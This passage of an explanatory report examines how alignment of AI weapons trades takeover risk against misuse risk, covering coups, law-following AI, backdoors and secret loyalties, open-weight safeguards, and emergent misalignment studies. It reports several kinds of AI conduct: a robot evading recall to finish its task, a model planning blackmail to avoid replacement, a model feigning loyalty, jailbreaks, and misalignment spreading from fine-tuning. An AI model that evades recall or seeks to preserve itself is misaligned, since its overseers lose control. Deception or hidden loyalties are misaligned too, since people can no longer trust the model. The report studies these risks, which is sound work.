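Because of these possibilities, they call the relation a tradeoff, not a logical necessity. Other things being equal, more alignment lowers the risk of takeover and raises the risk of misuse, but the size of each effect depends on the technique and who has access to it. Some designs might lower one risk without raising the other, such as a system that acts on learned habits without planning, or one whose goal has a natural end.

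They conclude that several current techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The techniques make behaviour predictable and give fine control over it, and designers can use them to overwrite goals that an earlier developer instilled. The authors admit that this is speculative and that they examined only a few techniques. They do not think people should give up on alignment, which may be worth the added risk of misuse.

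Companies want models to follow instructions whether or not anyone is worried about AI takeover, because customers pay for models that do. Keeping alignment methods secret would therefore probably deprive a tyrant of little. But aligning robot soldiers of ordinary ability does less to prevent a takeover. A drone that struggles to tell a truck from a tractor isn't going to take over the world, so making it more obedient mostly helps whoever gives the orders.

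### What soldiers' refusals have prevented

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their violence, and those people can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what would happen if rulers no longer needed them. They note that soldiers often refuse orders to assist in coups. In established democracies, soldiers generally support the constitution and expect their comrades to do the same, so a plotter has little reason to expect others to join.

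Officials have also refused orders. In October 1973, in what became known as the Saturday Night Massacre, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The next in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals made the order a public scandal that helped end Nixon's presidency.

Refusal is an unreliable check, though. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed very few people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small forces succeeded because the rest of the army, which could have beaten them, did not intervene.

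The possibility that soldiers will refuse orders protects a country mainly by leaving a plotter unsure how many will join him and how many will resist. Robots loyal to one person would remove much of this uncertainty. A few hundred could do what the sixty troops did without anyone having to recruit them, and if the rest of the army were also robots that obeyed the plotter, nobody would be left to stop him. Afterwards, loyal machines could replace striking workers, reluctant civil servants and eventually his own allies, and he could then commit atrocities without needing anyone's consent.

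This can happen even if the builder doesn't intend a coup. In one scenario from Forethought, an army under pressure from a rival hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. If the robots were trained by preference learning, this would mean that raters never compared an answer that obeys the law with one that obeys an unlawful order, so the robots' response to such an order would depend partly on luck.

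The scenario assumes AI far beyond what armies have today, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Today's drones could kill a minister but could not occupy government buildings or arrest legislators. The authors also point out that a coup might not require well-aligned AI, because a system that only pretended to be loyal could help the plotters take power and then take it from them. Misalignment is therefore poor protection against a tyrant, which weakens the idea that less alignment would at least reduce misuse.

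Human recruits arrive with a conscience that their commander didn't create and can't easily remove, but a robot soldier refuses orders only if someone with access to its training wanted it to. Human soldiers have still carried out many massacres under orders, and a robot army with firm refusals might behave better. Anyone who proposes making robots refuse, though, has to explain why a builder who prefers obedience would agree to it.

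### Serving everyone affected

The most direct remedy is to aim for value alignment by including everyone the machine affects in its alignment target. This answers Friederich's argument in principle.

War makes it hard to specify what an AI should be aligned to. Villagers, commanders and enemy soldiers want incompatible things, and somebody has to decide how much each of them counts. In preference learning, the raters and the people who write their instructions decide. If they consider only their own side's interests, the reward model will give no weight to anyone else's, even if the weapon is advertised as serving humanity.

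A good alignment target can also be replaced later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stress that designers can retrain a system that originally served everyone, and that a government or dictator can coerce the designers. The most hopeful possibility they raise is an AGI with a stable goal of resisting misuse, which might mostly succeed because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But a system that stops tyrants from changing its goals may also stop engineers who have found a mistake in them. Many safety researchers instead want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them after they are built, but this would also let whoever gains control of such a system retrain it as a weapon.

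Alignment training would protect the people a malicious developer wants to kill only if he considered their interests when he labeled the training data and then made sure that nobody, including himself, could retrain the machine, and he would not do either.

### Requiring machines to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, should be loyal to the people they serve but refuse to break the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which O'Keefe described to Lawfare as perfectly loyal and willing to break the law.

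Older writing assumed that programmers would have to translate legal rules into code. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks thought this would make lawful autonomous weapons hard to build, because the code would have to contain every applicable rule of the law of war. Current language models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them, so O'Keefe and colleagues think future agents could find the relevant law, keep up with changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. But a small drone with no radio link can't consult anyone, and its computer may not be powerful enough to run such a model.

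They propose that legislatures impose legal duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that fulfil them. Suing people afterwards is a weak safeguard in government, where legal immunity often protects officials. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that governments should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it power. There is a precedent in the law for human agents, such as employees. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, they keep their own duty to obey the law, so that their employers can't profit by having them break it.

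This suits the village example well because the law of war already forbids the massacre, so the builder doesn't have to decide which moral values the robot should hold. Other cases are harder. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that much law depends on human ideas such as intent, which don't apply straightforwardly to machines. Legislators also wrote these laws for people, and some acts that are harmless when one person does them may be dangerous when an enormous number of agents do them at once.

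Someone also has to interpret the law when it is unclear, and Forethought finds a danger in each of the several ways it considers. If the robots followed the intentions of the people who wrote their rules, those people could have secret intentions. If the robots deferred to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If the robots judged for themselves, a plotter could use AI to search for a loophole that they would accept but human officers would dismiss as absurd. Forethought's firmest recommendation is to test the robots on as many strange cases as possible before deployment.

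The larger weakness of training robots to follow the law is that rulers make the laws. If a dictator controls the legislature and the courts, a robot that follows domestic law will enforce his decrees more reliably than a policeman would. International law may still forbid what he orders, but he also chooses which laws the robot is trained to follow.

Law-following AI is still an early research programme. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) did not try to report a consensus. Relying on public demand to produce law-following AI looks unwise. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes the failure of an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until someone could make them safe.

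A builder who doesn't want a law-following weapon will make one only if somebody can compel him and inspect the result. In a country with working courts, this could restrain a weapons manufacturer and perhaps a president. The coup analysis also proposes limits that don't depend on the robots' judgement, such as dividing control among many officers and requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of robots. It says that a powerful leader could remove many of these limits, but suggests that some would-be tyrants are opportunists who would never try without an easy opening. These proposals are meant for democracies that adopt them in time, and offer little protection against a dictatorship or an armed group that already has the weapons.

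### Protecting against hidden loyalties

Even a willing government might receive robots that secretly serve someone else. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes two ways to arrange this. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. For example, an autonomous weapon with a backdoor might spare any target displaying a certain visual marker. A model with a secret loyalty doesn't need a trigger, because it works towards the goals of whoever it secretly serves whenever it has an opportunity.

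Backdoors already exist. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Secret loyalties are more speculative. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, but might soon.

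The head of an AI company is the person best placed to create a secret loyalty in AI systems. According to Forethought, a chief executive whose AI systems did most of the company's research could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would make its successors loyal to him too, and some of those might eventually design or control weapons. An army that examined only the finished robots would be checking several generations after the loyalty was introduced.

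Banerjee and Aarne recommend four kinds of defence:

- securing the computers on which developers train and run models
- checking where training data came from and whether anyone has poisoned it
- examining finished models, both by testing their behaviour and by analysing their weights
- monitoring models in use and blocking suspicious actions

They consider all four underdeveloped. Forethought also proposes that armies buy robots from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised company could not supply a whole army, and that the robots have an off-switch that does not depend on a neural network.

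These defences protect an owner from his supplier much better than they protect citizens from the owner. If the builder planted a secret loyalty, auditors need his training data, code and weights to find it, and he can refuse to hand them over. If a dictator openly orders robots that obey only him, auditors have nothing hidden to find. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", and the dictator authorised this one. If an engineer secretly trained the robots to refuse a massacre, that would count as sabotage, and a good audit would detect it.

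## How a malicious developer gets a capable model, and how long that takes

A dictator who orders his own robots has engineers, chips and money. A militia, a criminal gang or a poor state has less of each and may have to get its AI from someone else. It can send requests to a company's hosted model, adapt weights that others have trained, or train a model of its own. Which safeguards still work depends mostly on who holds the weights:

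| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight or stolen model | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Works much of the time | Removable | Builder leaves it out |
| Monitoring and account bans | Work | No effect | No effect |
| Patching or withdrawing the model | Works | Doesn't reach existing copies | No effect |
| Filtered training data | Limits some knowledge | Limits some knowledge and is hard to reverse | Builder leaves it out |
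| Limits on chips | No effect on a customer | Slow down large-scale use | Slow down large training runs, but not small ones |

### Using a company's hosted model

A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, screen their requests with classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous material) and close suspicious accounts. It can also fix its own mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version.

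Attackers can bypass these safeguards in some models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other models are harder to misuse. When the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the model refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. An attacker who depends on a jailbreak may lose it without warning, because the company can patch the model.

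A hosted model is of little use inside a robot soldier because the robot can't reach the company's servers if it loses its radio link. The model is more useful for writing the weapon's software, which can run without those servers. Screening will probably miss much of this work because the requests can look innocent. For example, code that keeps a cyclist centered in a sports broadcast would also keep a fleeing soldier centered in a weapon's camera.

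### Adapting an open-weight or stolen model

A company can't monitor someone who runs its model's weights on his own computers, and he can switch off any filter that came with the download. Enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safety training, so Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make undoing it laborious.

A malicious developer often has few safeguards to remove from an open-weight model. SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and military uses, and it refused none of them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

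A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it can't withdraw copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which will keep working. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that users have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

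Someone who steals a company's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads open ones, except that the thief may get the newest model instead of one that is months behind. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) lists competitors, nation-states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The company's best protection is to prevent the theft, because afterwards only what was trained into the weights can hinder the thief.

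### Defences that stay in the weights

The most promising defence of this kind is to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, so that an attacker who removes its refusals gains less. Researchers have mostly tested this on biology, where concern is high. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

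O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed such material before training and then tried to put it back. Their experiment had four steps:

1. A program searched every training document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90 per cent of the documents contained few or none and went straight into the training data.
2. In one version of the filter, a small neural network read some of the flagged documents and rescued the harmless ones. A stricter version discarded everything flagged, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the documents.
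3. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. A token is a word or part of a word. One model got unfiltered text for comparison.
4. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that stands in for the dangerous kind. Then they attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about the missing subjects.

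The filtered models did poorly on the stand-in questions and as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, which used about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers added after the main training, failed within a few hundred steps at most. The neural network in step 2 used less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, so a developer would have little reason to reject it as too expensive.

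It is less clear how much protection this provides. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker who can run a hundred can almost certainly run thousands. Good training material may be harder to find. The harmless stand-in material and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material could be much harder to assemble. The models were also small, handled only text, and were weaker than other open models of their size. A better attack might still succeed where an earlier one failed.

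The filtered models could also use the missing information if someone included it in their input. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. A person who can find the information can usually read it without a model, which makes this weakness less worrying.

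The best result of 2026 suggests that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual tokens from the model's training instead of discarding whole documents, so they could keep the rest of a useful article that contained a dangerous sentence. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents discarded, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss elsewhere, and were easier to teach to refuse medical questions properly. But 1.8 billion weights is tiny by current standards, and the researchers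 lacked the resources to test dangerous abilities directly.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks do less damage. This approach has a worse record so far. O'Brien and colleagues decided against one well-known method because other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up the simulated attacks.

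Filtering training data does little to prevent robot soldiers. It seems to work on precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but poorly on tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can remove a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one, such as attacking computers and defending them. Recognising people in pictures is an extreme case, because a robot soldier would use the same ability to find targets that a self-driving car needs to avoid running people over. Filtering people out of the training pictures would ruin the model for nearly every customer.

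### Training from scratch

Other developers' safeguards don't constrain someone who trains his own model, but most groups can't afford to train the most capable ones. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, though a state could find the money. The software in a simple attack drone is much cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify everyday photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. A weapon builder would pay more, because his pictures show camouflaged vehicles and smoke, and somebody has to collect and label them. But he doesn't need one of the most capable models, and an army at war has plenty of drone video.

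Pilz and colleagues also describe performance ceilings, points beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a modern laboratory has almost no advantage at that task. Target recognition may have a similar ceiling for a builder who doesn't care whom he kills, but a drone that spares farmers and surrendering soldiers needs much better software. The least discriminating weapons are therefore the easiest to make, and controls on advanced AI are unlikely to stop them.

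### Delay as a form of protection

For abilities that do need an advanced model, such as planning a campaign or breaking into a well-defended network, most malicious developers have to wait. The model that Pilz and colleagues propose explains why the wait ends. A developer spends i dollars on training, and the money buys a number of calculations, f_h(i), that depends on the price of hardware. Algorithms turn those calculations into performance, p:

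p = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders can also build more capable models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that software improvements let developers reach the same capability each year with about one-sixth as much training computation as the year before. If the price of computing stayed the same, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $17 million a year later, $2.8 million after two years and less than $500,000 after three. A company that kept spending $100 million could, after one year, train a model that would previously have cost $600 million.

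The leader stays ahead in this example, but that is only partly reassuring, because the harm a model can do depends on its own abilities rather than on how far it trails the leader. If a certain level of ability is enough to shut down a power station, the latecomer will eventually reach it, however far ahead the leader is by then.

The wait may be longer than in the example because real leaders increase their spending. They also keep their best algorithms secret, so outsiders' costs may fall more slowly than the leaders' costs.

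Someone who downloads a model doesn't pay to train it but does pay for computing every time they run it. These running costs are falling too, but estimates of how fast vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $1,000 to run today would cost $100 after one year and $10 after two.

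Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Researchers used GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, according to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If that price also fell to $10, it would deter almost no one.

### How far behind the open models are

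Free, open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few months. In its latest estimate for hacking, from 16 October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap in general ability was shorter in Epoch AI's latest estimate, from May, with the best open-weight models trailing the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

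Using its own tests, AISI estimated the hacking gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against a company network, which require long planning. AISI considers the result on simulated attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may make open models look closer than they are. The gap was about seven months on an Epoch AI test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, a skill closer to what a humanoid robot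 needs. Half a year is a reasonable working figure for the lag.

A lag of half a year can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. A downloaded model also needs suitable hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier, but a small drone carries a less powerful computer than one with such a card.

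Leading developers can use the time before a malicious developer gets a capable model to work on safety or build defences, and everyone else can use it to prepare. Six months is long enough to fix security flaws in a browser and persuade most people to update it. It is probably too short for a hospital to replace its old computers, and certainly too short for governments to negotiate a treaty.

### What lengthens or shortens the delay

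The United States tries to lengthen the delay by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Even if those companies aren't malicious, slowing their work also delays everyone waiting to download their models, including malicious developers.

China does appear to be short of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A laboratory with 7 per cent of its rival's computing capacity would need about a year and a half to catch up with the rival's present model if software improved sixfold a year. This comparison is rough, because a company doesn't have to use a whole data centre for one model. Still, Chinese developers trail by much less than a year and a half, which suggests that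 they have other help.

Renting has been one way to get computing power. Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing any. Export controls that cover only shipments don't prevent this, so a government that wants to stop it has to regulate remote use as well.

Even a strict chip rule can't recall model weights that are already public, and it becomes less effective as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. It also does little about small computers on resale markets, like the Nvidia computer in the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

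A developer can shorten the delay through distillation, which means sending a stronger model a great many questions and training his own model on the answers. He gets some of the stronger model's ability without paying for the research behind it, and he can leave the refusals out of the training data. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models.

It is unclear how much distillation has narrowed the gap. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. A company can watch for customers who send a suspicious number of questions, so monitoring hosted models offers some protection even against people who train their own.

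If a company publishes its best model or a spy steals a copy, a malicious developer can get that model without delay, so later estimates of the gap don't apply to it.

### The case for open release

Open release benefits many users, including safety researchers. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the best of its time. A hospital or a ministry can run an open model on its own machines without sending private data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Open models can also be cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

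Open models help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its defenses in a week, the time a criminal gang may need to change its tactics. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, though they would adapt even more slowly without access to a cheap, capable model.

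The strongest argument for openness is that widely available weights make it harder for a few people to keep a near-monopoly on obedient AI, which Simon Friederich warned could let them become tyrants. But gangs and terrorists who could not have trained the model themselves can also get the weights. Which danger is greater depends on what the model can do. If it could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, one bad user in a million would be too many, and the developer would have good reason to keep the weights private or to filter out that knowledge before release.

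Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to publish the weights. When a model is advanced enough to be dangerous, Pilz and colleagues would give its weights only to responsible researchers.

Keeping model weights private would do less to prevent robot soldiers than to prevent biological weapons. Armies can train their own models, and the software for a simple attack drone is already cheap. The restriction would mostly affect groups too poor to train anything advanced, including some that are defending themselves.

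## Whether a machine built to kill stays under its builder's control

Hinton thinks a builder may be wrong to trust his own robot soldier. He argues that to make the soldier effective, the builder must let it decide how to carry out its orders, and that a machine that chooses its own methods may end up with objectives the builder never gave it.

### From effectiveness to disobedience

Hinton made this argument in the same week as his remark about robot soldiers. Nguyen, in *'Godfather of AI' warns that 'bad actors like Putin or DeSantis' could*, quotes him as adding that for Putin's robots to be good at killing, "you don't want to micromanage them", and they have to work out the method themselves. Taylor (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*, reports that he also described a worst case to the BBC, in which Putin gives robots the ability to create their own subgoals,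 one of which might eventually be "I need to get more power".

A subgoal is a goal that a system adopts because achieving it helps the system reach a goal it already has. Hinton's example is that travelling from Switzerland to North America requires getting to an airport first. In the July 2025 interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said that an AI agent must be able to create subgoals, and that gaining power is an obvious one because it helps with most other goals. Survival is another, since a machine can't finish a task once someone destroys it or switches it off.

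He thinks that a chatbot could arrive at self-preservation by reasoning, but that the makers of battle robots would build it in. Later that month, he told One Decision that a battle robot would need goals like "don't get wiped out" and something like the amygdala, a part of the human brain involved in fear, so that it would run away from a bigger robot.

The reasoning that leads a robot to flee the enemy is useful to its builder, but it can also lead the robot to evade the builder's control. Suppose a robot has orders to destroy ten trucks, and its software ranks plans by how many trucks each would destroy on average. There is a 10 per cent chance that the commander will recall it before it starts. The robot destroys an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9 trucks if it leaves its radio receiver on, and all ten if it switches the receiver off. The software therefore chooses to switch the receiver off,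 even without any fear of death or dislike of the commander.

More generally, if the chance of a recall is p and there are N trucks, the robot gives up an average of pN trucks by obeying recalls. The builder can subtract a penalty larger than pN for switching off the receiver, but flying behind a hill, where the signal can't reach, has the same effect, so he has to anticipate that too. He could instead reward the robot for obeying a recall, but if the reward is worth more than the ten trucks, the robot's best plan is to provoke a recall by behaving alarmingly.

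Gaining power would also help the robot complete its task. It could destroy the trucks more reliably if it first took over twenty other drones, even if nobody had authorised it to command them.

A builder can leave a robot few ways to gain power by limiting how long it operates, where it may go and what it may do. Hinton himself said that his claim holds only "other things being equal". But these limits also reduce what the robot can achieve, and he expects a ruthless builder to want results.

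Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, is less worried. According to the interviewer in the Digital Watch transcript, he thinks current systems are too limited to be very dangerous, and that people would have to design bad intentions into them. Weapon builders do design in an intention to harm somebody, so his second point is less reassuring for weapons than for chatbots. Still, designing a machine to attack enemy soldiers doesn't in itself give it any reason to attack its owner.

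Hinton cites a test as evidence that models can turn to self-preservation. In it, a model read emails showing that an engineer was having an affair. The testers told the model that this engineer was about to replace it with a better system, and it planned to blackmail him. Hinton says nobody had trained it to do that. The test makes his mechanism more plausible, but it is weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use, because the testers supplied both the threat of replacement and the means of blackmail.

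### What today's weapons can do

Most of the robot soldiers now in use lack the abilities that Hinton's argument requires:

| Step in the argument | Drone with targeting software | General system that makes plans |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own methods | Only within a fixed routine, such as which truck to hit | Yes, and this is the reason to use one |
| Forms subgoals | No | Yes |
| Protects itself | Only if the builder programs it to evade attack | Possibly, as a means to almost any goal |
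| Seeks more power | No | Possibly, if its options allow it |

A drone that recognises a truck and steers towards it is correcting its course without making a plan. Its software has no representation of being recalled, so it can't infer that a recall would interfere with its task. Most attack drones also explode when they hit their target, so self-preservation would do little to help them complete their task.

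The builders of autonomous weapons can still lose control of them in ordinary ways. The software may misidentify a friendly vehicle as an enemy one, or a drone may keep flying after the commander has changed his mind. The quadcopters in the Ukrainian "Terminator" test reportedly had no radio link, so nobody could have called them back.

Hinton expects swarms of drones that need at most short-range communication and make decisions too fast for people to take part. A swarm can coordinate by simple rules, such as never attacking a target a neighbour has already chosen, so it doesn't have to plan either. But it could repeat one drone's mistake many times before anyone noticed.

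General models that can plan will probably reach armies first as advisers. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model for soldiers that runs on a laptop without a network connection. Its makers suggest using it for combat medicine, vehicle maintenance and military planning. An officer can ignore such a model or turn it off, so the danger of losing control is small until an army connects the model to weapons or stops checking its advice.

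A builder might not always be able to switch a machine off. Hinton told One Decision that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had suggested a big button for turning AI off. Hinton thinks an AI more intelligent than people could persuade whoever guarded the button not to press it, or interfere with the mechanism. A simple drone could do neither, but it cannot be stopped once it is out of radio contact.

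### Whether training in one kind of harm spreads

A builder might lose control of his machine through its training, even if he gives it no freedom to choose its methods. If teaching a model to do one harmful thing made it harmful in general, a robot soldier might become a danger to its own side.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that something like this can happen. They released their first results in February 2025 and published further experiments in Nature the following January. Their main experiment had three steps:

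1. They collected 6,000 requests for help with programming and paired each with code that contained a security flaw. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned security.
2. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples. Afterwards it wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar requests.
3. They asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones.

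The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original GPT-4o. Its answers included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion of a contract killer for a user who was tired of her husband. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The model had lost intent alignment as well as value alignment, because the users had not asked for anything harmful.

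Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests did not have it either. In the third control, the model learned from the same insecure code but did not become broadly misaligned when the user in each example had asked for that code, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply. Secretly adding a flaw to someone's program looks malicious in a way that supplying one on request does not.

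Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal, unlike the power-seeking that Hinton described. Their model also mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests. A robot soldier with this problem would be less like a rebel than a soldier who sometimes gave his comrades terrible advice, which could still be deadly.

### Causes and remedies

Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and lists of numbers. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on 14,927 of them, without the instructions. The trained model gave misaligned answers, particularly when the questions had the same format as the training data.

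One explanation is that a model learns something like a malicious character from human writing, and narrow training strengthens it. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that fit this idea, and altering them changes how often a model misbehaves. Other explanations emphasize the intention implied by the data or details of the training process. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) consider the question open because each explanation rests on different models, data and tests.

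To make comparison easier, they fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 sets of harmful data and tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. They measured how much of the remaining room for misbehaviour each model used up:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

Here r is the share of answers showing the misbehaviour. If r rises from 20 to 60 per cent, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. A Δ of 0 means that training did not change r, and a Δ of 1 is the worst possible result.

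The averages ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to the models' size. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also got worse at ordinary tasks. Qwen's near-zero score may reflect its unusual design, which let the fine-tuning method adjust only part of the model. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set of data, so chance may account for some of the differences.

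The eight models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the questions from Betley and colleagues' original experiment, which is a reason for caution about that experiment. More specific tests detected some change, particularly in discrimination. So the effect is real in some models, but a builder can't assume that another model will react the same way.

The remedies are incomplete. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent after training on risky financial advice. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty as it answered lowered the rate to between 21 and 24 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found none that clearly reduced harm outside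 the narrow task while teaching that task equally well.

More training can also reverse the effect, though perhaps less easily than it first seemed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples appeared to fix a model almost at once, but most of the apparent improvement was due to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could move models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

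The most worrying finding for a weapon builder is that remedies for misbehavior can hide it. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which treated models passed standard tests but misbehaved again when something in the context triggered it. A weapon could likewise pass every trial on a test range and then misbehave when something in battle triggered it.

### Whether training for lawful combat has the same effect

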